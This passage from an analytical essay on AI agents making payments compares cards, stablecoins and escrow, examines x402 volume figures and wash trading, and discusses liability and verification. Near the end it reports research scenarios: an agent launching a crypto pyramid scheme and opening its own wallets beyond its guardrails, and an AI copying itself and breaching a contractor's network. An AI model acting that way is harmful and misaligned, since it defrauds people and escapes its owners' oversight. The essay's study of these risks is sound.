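Some of the best objections to stablecoins come from Kominers's own firm. In a16z crypto's *Agentic commerce won’t kill cards, but it’ll open a gap* (early 2026), investment partner Noah Levine argues that cards will probably dominate agents' purchases from existing merchants. Cards provide credit and let customers dispute charges, for example when a hotel doesn't match its listing. Agents can use cards as phones and watches do, by carrying a token that stands in for the owner's card number. Levine also doubts that small payments will defeat the card companies, since Visa has handled more than 2 billion transit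 fares by combining each day's taps into one settlement.

Levine thinks stablecoins could serve sellers that card processors would turn down. Suppose someone spends four hours building a financial-data tool with AI. Over the next week, it gets 40,000 requests from one customer's agent, which pays $0.001 for each, or $40 in all. The tool has no website and no company behind it. A processor that accepted the seller would be liable for any fraud, so it would probably refuse, leaving stablecoins as the seller's only way to get paid.

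This supports Kominers's example of hiring a statistics bot much better than his example of booking a flight. Levine also gives blockchains a smaller role than Kominers does. He expects the ordinary payment system to serve these sellers eventually, as it came to serve earlier waves of new merchants, whereas Kominers wants blockchains to be the lasting foundation for connecting future agents.

Increase, a payments company, goes further and says "the existing rails are best." It predicts that agents will make far more payments within two years but that the mix of payment methods will hardly change. It also expects sellers to settle small usage-based charges in batches. Increase offers access to those rails, so it has an interest in the answer, as a16z does.

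Programmable payments don't require a blockchain either. The Machine Payments Protocol from Stripe and Tempo handles cards as well as crypto, and Dune, a blockchain data company, reports that Visa has released a test version of a tool that lets agents pay by card from a command line. Wallets may still be more flexible. The newsletter Fintech Brainfood argues that an agent that manages other agents can create as many sub-wallets as it needs, each with its own spending rules, while each new virtual card might cost $5. The difference would matter to an agent that hires fifty short-lived helpers, but not to one that books a flight.

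### Paying each model for its contribution

Kominers also wrote in a16z crypto's predictions for 2026 that when researchers layer several models, crypto can help them credit and pay each one. But someone has to decide what each model's contribution was worth before a smart contract can divide the fee.

Suppose one model drafts an analysis worth $40, and a second model's corrections raise its value to $100. The second model would have produced nothing alone. Economists often divide such gains using the Shapley value, which averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could have joined. If the drafting model joins first, it adds $40 and the correcting model adds $60. If the correcting model joins first, it adds nothing, and the drafting model then adds $100. Averaging the two orders gives the drafting model $70 and the correcting model $30.

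To calculate this, the researcher needs to know what every combination of models would have produced. There are 3 combinations for two models and 1,023 for ten. The same model can also give different answers on different runs, and it may take years to find out what a research idea was worth.

Providers could also increase their share by entering the same model more than once. If two rival models could each have found the whole answer alone, each earns half. But if the owner of one enters it twice under different names, that owner earns two thirds. This is easier on a blockchain where anyone can open any number of wallets, unless there is a reliable way to tell who controls each one.

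Harkavy's plan to pay every source behind a purchase has the same problem, with many more contributors. Harkavy acknowledges that the plan needs a way to value different contributions fairly. Posted prices, which x402 already uses, avoid the problem.

### How much agents are paying

The analytics company Chainalysis counted about 138.5 million x402 transactions on Base by the end of September 2026, according to *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026). Keyrock's widely quoted figures are 176 million transactions worth a total of $73 million. That works out to an average payment of about 41 cents. People sometimes quote an average of 31 cents alongside these figures, but that would imply a total of only $55 million. Harvey's summary gives no average but puts the median between 1 and 10 cents, which is a better guide to a typical payment because a few large transfers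 pull the average up.

Harvey also writes that "agents" made these payments, but nobody can tell that from a blockchain. An ordinary script leaves the same record as an AI agent, and so does wash trading, in which someone sends money back and forth between their own wallets to make a service look busy. Wash trading costs almost nothing on x402 because the facilitator pays the gas.

The usual ways of catching wash trading look for payments that are automatic, regular and identical, but honest agents pay like that too. Ling and colleagues instead checked whether money reached anyone outside the group of wallets that sent it. They studied payments on Base from September 2025 to June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total, and sorted them into three groups:

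- **Fictitious (21% of payments).** A wallet paid itself, or the money went around a closed loop. Three wallets made 27 million payments, almost all to themselves, and stopped within the same two seconds in November 2025.
- **Internal (64%).** Payer and seller belonged to one linked group. In the largest case, a funder supplied 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to a single address, and 98% of the money then went back to the funder. Some internal payments may come from platforms that manage wallets for real customers.
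- **Unattributed (15%).** The money reached someone outside any group that Ling and colleagues could identify.

They could trace only $187,861 of the unattributed money to a service in the catalog. Real independent demand is therefore between that figure and $20.3 million, the total they couldn't prove was fictitious.

Hodge tried to separate agents from other software. Removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million of the $52.7 million paid on three blockchains since May 2025. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like the work of agents. Hodge counted only payers whose amounts varied, so he would have missed an agent that always pays the same amount. The number of agents peaked in mid-2026 and then fell.

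Other filters produce different totals. Levine, in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, compared three figures for the same 30 days in early 2026: $24 million in press reports, $3 million on the blockchain, and $1.6 million after an Artemis analyst removed wallets that paid themselves or cycled funds. Visa and Artemis counted $15.0 million over 109.6 million transactions up to April 2026, after removing wash trades and tests. That is about 14 cents per transaction, although Visa describes the average as a fraction of a cent. Their filter must be much more lenient than the one Ling and colleagues used, which left only 20.5 million payments unattributed on Base two months later.

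Bitquery's $2.6 billion for August 2026 covers every payment on five blockchains that used the same signing method as x402, and 88% of the money was people moving funds between blockchains. Two repetitive flows made up 83% of the small payments that Bitquery attributes to agents. In one, a single wallet bought from the same seller three times a second for 52 days. Excluding those two flows, about 2.2 million payments a month remained.

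Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) likewise reported in July that x402 volumes had fallen substantially, and raised the possibility that rewards had inflated the early numbers. It also reported that OpenAI had withdrawn its checkout pilot, so card payments by agents have had early difficulties too.

There do seem to be some real customers. According to Levine, agents and developers mostly buy tools such as web scraping at a cent per query. The sellers also take cards, but x402 lets a buyer try a tool once without subscribing. Bitquery found that the median seller on Base earned $2.50 in August. But about three quarters of the roughly 1,300 sellers that received at least ten payments in July were still trading a month later.

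## Who can be trusted, and who answers when an agent's purchase goes wrong?

Kominers has backed three safeguards that could help strangers trade through agents: limits enforced by code, credentials showing that an account belongs to a real person, and reputations that people can carry between platforms. These make cheating harder and cap losses, but they don't determine who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Kominers seems to have published nothing on legal liability for agents' purchases, and his support for technical limits doesn't show who he thinks should bear the loss.

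### Limits that code enforces

In a16z crypto's June 2025 collection, Kominers gave Halliday's protocol as his example of a guardrail but didn't explain how its protections work. A smart contract can block any payment outside the owner's rules, so even if a dishonest seller fools the agent, the seller can't raise the spending cap.

A rule only roughly captures what someone wants, though. At a June 2026 roundtable that Clifford Chance summarized, participants discussed a shopper who sets a £200 limit and whose agent finds the product for £202. A contract would refuse the purchase, although many shoppers would gladly pay the extra £2. The same contract would approve £199 for something the shopper can't use. Participants thought a well-scoped mandate would answer many later questions about liability. But they worried that people will come to instruct agents in open-ended conversation, which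 makes it much less clear what those people have agreed to.

### Proof of personhood

Drain and Kominers want proof of personhood to work like a driver's license that any website, including future ones, can check without a gatekeeper's permission. A user would obtain the credential once and control it from then on. They expect adoption to encourage more adoption, since each site that accepts a credential makes it more useful to its holders.

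In a market full of agents, a credential that limits each person to one account would mainly help by stopping one owner from posing as several. A model's owner couldn't enter it twice to collect a larger share of a fee, unless they borrowed a friend's credential. But the credential doesn't show that its holder is honest, can pay, or approved a particular purchase. It also hides the holder's name by design, so it's of little use to someone who wants to sue.

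### Reputation that travels

Kominers's work on reputation dates from 2021 and is about people. *A Novel Framework for Reputation-Based Systems*, by Esber and Kominers, starts from a paradox. Suppose a charity gives a token to everyone who completes 500 hours of community service. If holders can sell the token, nobody can tell whether a holder did the work or bought the token. The token then stops being good evidence of service, which also makes it less valuable to buyers.

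Their solution uses two tokens. "Points" record contributions and can't be transferred. People who hold points receive "coins" at regular intervals, which they can sell. Points can also lose value over time so that early members have to keep contributing.

Two months later, in a16z crypto's *Decentralized Identity*, they proposed that a person's crypto wallet could serve as a permanent public profile. They acknowledged that a transaction record lacks context, that an old mistake may follow someone forever, and that wallets offered little protection against loss or theft.

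Agents would add problems of their own. An owner who can't sell an agent's points can still sell the keys to the wallet that holds them. A developer could earn a good record with a careful, expensive model and then switch to a cheap one under the same name. Because x402 payments cost so little, a seller can build a history by buying from itself.

Broner and Neville have each proposed IDs for agents. Broner's "passport" would serve as a wallet, list an agent's capabilities, version history and track record, and show whom it works for. The version history would help with the swapped model if the developer fills it in honestly. Neville's "know your agent" idea, in a16z crypto's 2026 predictions, borrows from the identity checks that banks run on customers. Agents would carry signed credentials linking each one to "its principal, its constraints, and its liability." A credential can name the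 person who accepts liability, but making that person pay still requires a contract or a court.

Kominers signed neither proposal, and he isn't among the six contributors named in a16z crypto's *Agents are starting to operate real systems*, the newsletter version of the firm's later article on agent identity.

### A ticket for the wrong day

The invented traveler from earlier has to be in Chicago by Tuesday and has given an agent a smart contract with a $400 cap, a list of approved airlines and a Tuesday deadline for payments. On Sunday, the agent buys a $380 non-refundable ticket for Wednesday. The contract allows the purchase because the airline is on the list, the price is under the cap, and the agent paid in time. The traveler has lost $380 and still has no flight that arrives by Tuesday.

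The contract could also have checked the arrival date, if the airline published it in a form the contract could read. But the traveler would have had to think of that rule beforehand, and it would not catch other mistakes, such as a ticket to the wrong airport.

The traveler bears the loss unless someone else has to pay. Clifford Chance says no legally recognized framework exists for delegating payment authority to an AI agent that isn't a legal person. Several roundtable participants thought this was less new than it sounds, because the law has already dealt with automated trading and documents signed by AI. They considered liability relatively clear when a consumer sets the mandate in advance.

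**The agent's provider** looks like the best target for a claim because its product ignored a plain instruction, but its terms of service may exclude the claim. The lawyers Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues note in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* that it's still unclear how US courts will apply product liability, consumer protection and agency law to AI.

A provider might argue that nobody could have predicted the error. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, disputes the common assumption that AI's unpredictability breaks the chain of causation that liability requires. The provider might also blame the company that trained the model. *AI Agents are not ready* describes a basic difficulty here for US agency law, which assumes one principal and one agent, while trainers, hosts, app developers and users all shape what an AI agent does. In practice, few people would hire a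 lawyer for a dispute about $380.

**The airline** sold what the agent ordered. The traveler would have a claim if the airline's website had shown the wrong date, but the error might be hard to prove. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which tests how well merchants' websites work for agents, describes a hotel booking where the only record of the displayed terms was the agent's own. Payment protocols produce a signed record of the transaction but not of the decision behind it. The traveler would be in a better position if the airline's own agent had made the booking, because a merchant would clearly answer for an agent it deploys, according to roundtable participants.

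The payment firm would have to refund the money only if the law or its own rules required it, which depends on how the traveler paid.

### Cards, stablecoins and escrow

Regulation E is the main protection for transfers from a US consumer's bank account, including debit card payments. It covers "unauthorized" transfers, which someone else makes without actual authority from the consumer. Klungness and colleagues explain that nobody has settled whether giving an agent access to an account authorizes what it then does, or what happens when the agent violates its instructions. The Chicago agent kept to its cap but broke its instruction about the date, so both sides would have an argument about whether the purchase was authorized.

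Credit cards come under a separate federal law, which lets cardholders dispute unauthorized charges and charges for goods that didn't arrive as agreed. The Wednesday ticket did arrive as agreed, so a card protects the traveler less than people might expect, though the issuer might still give a refund as a courtesy.

The traveler has less recourse when the payment is in stablecoins. Klungness and colleagues write that Regulation E's protections don't yet extend to crypto payment systems. A basic x402 payment is also final, so the traveler gets a refund only if the seller chooses to send a new payment.

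Sellers could add a holding period. Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, propose one for purchases where delivery comes later. They work at XDC AI, which would operate the system, and they haven't yet measured how a live version performs. For the Chicago ticket, it would work like this:

1. The airline's offer fixes the price, the deadlines and the refund rules, and the agent signs it.
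2. The $380 goes into escrow, a smart contract that holds the money for now.
3. The airline's booking system reports that it has issued the ticket, and software run by the operator signs a receipt.
4. The operator releases the money to the airline. If it doesn't do so before a deadline, the traveler can take the money back.
5. If the traveler cancels later, the airline's fare rules determine the refund, which for this ticket is zero.

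The table compares three kinds of failure.

| What went wrong | Credit card | Basic x402 payment | Escrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief controlled the agent | Cardholder can dispute the charge | No reversal | Operator can cancel before the airline gets the money |
| The airline never issued a ticket | Cardholder can dispute the charge | Airline has to agree to a refund | Traveler can take the money back after the deadline, unless the operator has wrongly released it |
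| The agent chose the wrong day | Probably no right to a refund | No right to reverse the payment | No refund under the fare rules |

Cards therefore clearly protect buyers from theft and non-delivery better than basic stablecoin payments do, but they may offer no more protection when an agent makes a bad choice, which is the risk that grows as people delegate more.

When an agent makes a bad choice, a record of the user's instructions may be more useful than a reversible payment. Google's AP2 produces signed mandates that record the user's instructions and the specific purchase. If one mandate recorded the instruction "arrive by Tuesday" and the other recorded a Wednesday flight, the traveler would have good evidence against the agent's provider. But Klungness and colleagues point out that no court or regulator has tested such records.

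US Senator Mark Warner has introduced a bill to create a federal framework for consumer-facing agents, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The UK Treasury has signaled that its coming payments legislation will cover agents, Clifford Chance reports.

### Checking whether a seller delivered

Escrow doesn't settle how anyone can know that the seller delivered. The receipt in Mohammadkhani and colleagues' design shows only that the operator's software produced a statement that the booking system reported a ticket. *TessPay* (2026) proposes a "verify-then-pay" system. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, lists the link between payment and service as one of the remaining research gaps.

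Kominers studied a version of this problem with Jason Milionis, Jens Ernstberger, Joseph Bonneau and Tim Roughgarden in *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (2025). In their model, a "source" knows something nobody else can check directly, such as where its server is. Several "observers" take measurements related to the truth, but the source can distort them. The source and observers are all self-interested and may lie.

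Suppose a server is somewhere along a road, with observers at kilometers 0 and 10. Each observer estimates its distance from the server by timing a reply. The server can delay its reply to seem farther away, but it can't reply early to seem closer.

- **The server is at kilometer 4.** The true distances are 4 and 6. To pass for a server at kilometer 7, it would need distances of 7 and 3, and it can't shrink 6 to 3.
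- **The server is at kilometer 12.** The true distances are 12 and 2. By delaying both replies, it can produce 15 and 5, exactly what a server at kilometer 15 would produce.

Milionis and colleagues call a source identifiable if no pattern of measurements it can produce under one truth is also possible under another. The server between the observers is identifiable, unlike the one beyond them. In two or more dimensions, observers should surround every place the source might be.

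If the source is identifiable, the following mechanism makes honesty pay:

1. The observers report their measurements.
2. The source reports the truth and the odds of each possible set of measurements.
3. Each observer reports which truth those odds imply and how likely its own measurement was.
4. Each observer predicts the measurement of another observer, chosen at random.
5. The mechanism pays the source for odds that fit the reported measurements, plus a bonus if every observer names the same truth as the source. Observers earn money for good predictions that are consistent with their partner's, plus a bonus for agreeing on the truth.

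The source's payment uses a proper scoring rule, a formula that pays most on average for stating the real odds. For example, suppose a service works 70% of the time and earns 1 minus the squared error of its forecast. It averages 0.79 if it forecasts 70% and 0.75 if it forecasts 90%.

The main result is that if the source is identifiable, honesty is an equilibrium in which anyone who lies alone expects to earn less. Any equilibrium that reveals less information pays the group less in total. If there's even a small chance that one observer always tells the truth, the honest equilibrium is the only one. If the source isn't identifiable, no payment scheme can make honesty strictly best. These results assume that there are at least two observers, that everyone is rational, risk-neutral and aware of which distortions are possible, and that each measurement carries some information about the others.

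The paper applies the model to decentralized physical infrastructure, such as checking a server's location or bandwidth. Milionis and colleagues stress that the model is more general, and compare it to judging a job applicant from references the applicant may have influenced. It could probably be adapted to a data service that many agents use, with the customers as observers. It is a poor fit for a one-off report for a single buyer, because there is only one observer, and paying others to check would cost more than a 2-cent purchase is worth. If a fake simulation looks just like a real one to everyone who examines it, the impossibility result applies.

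Collusion is a more serious problem for open markets. If the observer at kilometer 10 works for the server, only the observer at kilometer 0 is left, and the server at kilometer 4 can pass for one at kilometer 7. Milionis and colleagues prove that no mechanism can resist this unless the remaining observers can identify the source on their own. On an open network, a seller can create its own observers. The researchers conclude that networks must address this by restricting who may join, assuming more trust, or both.

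This is a problem for Kominers's case for networks that anyone can join. Openness does help in one way, since a large crowd is more likely to include an honest observer. Proof of personhood would also make fake observers harder to create, though it wouldn't stop a seller from paying real people to lie. None of this helps the traveler, because everyone agrees on what the airline delivered.

### Agents that hold their own money

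Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, worry about much worse outcomes than a wasted ticket. Their main example is an agent that someone tells to increase its cryptocurrency holdings, and that does so by launching a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. They describe three dangers:

- **Autonomy.** No bank can halt the payments, and nobody can delete the contract, so it may go on taking victims' money after the agent has stopped running.
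- **Anonymity.** Investigators may be unable to trace the scheme to the agent, or even to tell that an agent created it.
- **Automaticity.** A smart contract pays without either side having to trust the other, so an agent could use one to recruit accomplices who don't know they are working for software.

Kominers values blockchains partly because no single company can change the rules later. Marino and Juels worry about that same feature because it may leave nobody able to step in.

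A defender of Kominers's view could reply that Marino and Juels also recommend spending limits, so they agree with him about the value of guardrails. They also acknowledge that exchanges can identify customers, that public ledgers help investigators, and that issuers of major stablecoins can freeze funds. Nearly all x402 payments use USDC, so most agent payments today use money that an issuer can freeze. But this creates a problem for Kominers's argument, because the issuer could also freeze an honest agent's funds.

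Another reply is that hard limits may be easier to offer than human supervision. Klungness and colleagues explain that a US platform that can pause or redirect payments may need money transmission licenses, even if it uses that power only to prevent fraud. A tool that only carries out payments the user has already authorized is less likely to need them.

These replies work better for agents whose owners want to control them. A guardrail limits only the wallet it's attached to, and Marino and Juels think agents might learn to open their own wallets.

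### Which AI did it?

*How to Count AIs*, a 2026 legal proposal by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, deals with cases where nobody can tell which agent caused the harm. In their hypothetical example, a homeowner asks an AI to speed up the internet connection. The AI makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the change.

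Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for AI agents. "Thin" identity connects each action to a human principal, so the law can hold that person responsible where appropriate. "Thick" identity picks out the agent as a lasting unit with coherent goals, so the law can penalize it directly. They think the law will need thick identity because agents make many decisions that no human reviews.

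Their solution to both is the Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Only actions carrying its digital certificate would count as its own, and an AI manager could give other AIs limited permission to use that certificate. Arbel and colleagues expect AIs to share control only with others that have the same goals, because sharing it more widely would put the A-corp's resources at risk. Each A-corp should therefore come to behave like a single agent that responds to fines.

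In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) is more doubtful that incentives and enforcement will work on systems that act so fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. *AI Agents are not ready* goes further, arguing that liability can't deter AI agents at all. Some of the roundtable participants thought agent identity was a distraction and that the law should treat agents like other software.

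Supporters of Kominers's program could welcome much of this, since wallets and smart contracts are a natural way to give an A-corp its own property and limited permissions. But Arbel and colleagues don't think voluntary adoption will be enough. They discuss legal mandates, which would be hard to combine with a network that anyone can join without permission.

In the Chicago case, everyone already knows which agent bought the ticket. If an A-corp ran the travel service, the traveler would have a clear defendant. The traveler would still have to show that the A-corp owed a refund, and the A-corp would need to have $380 to pay it.
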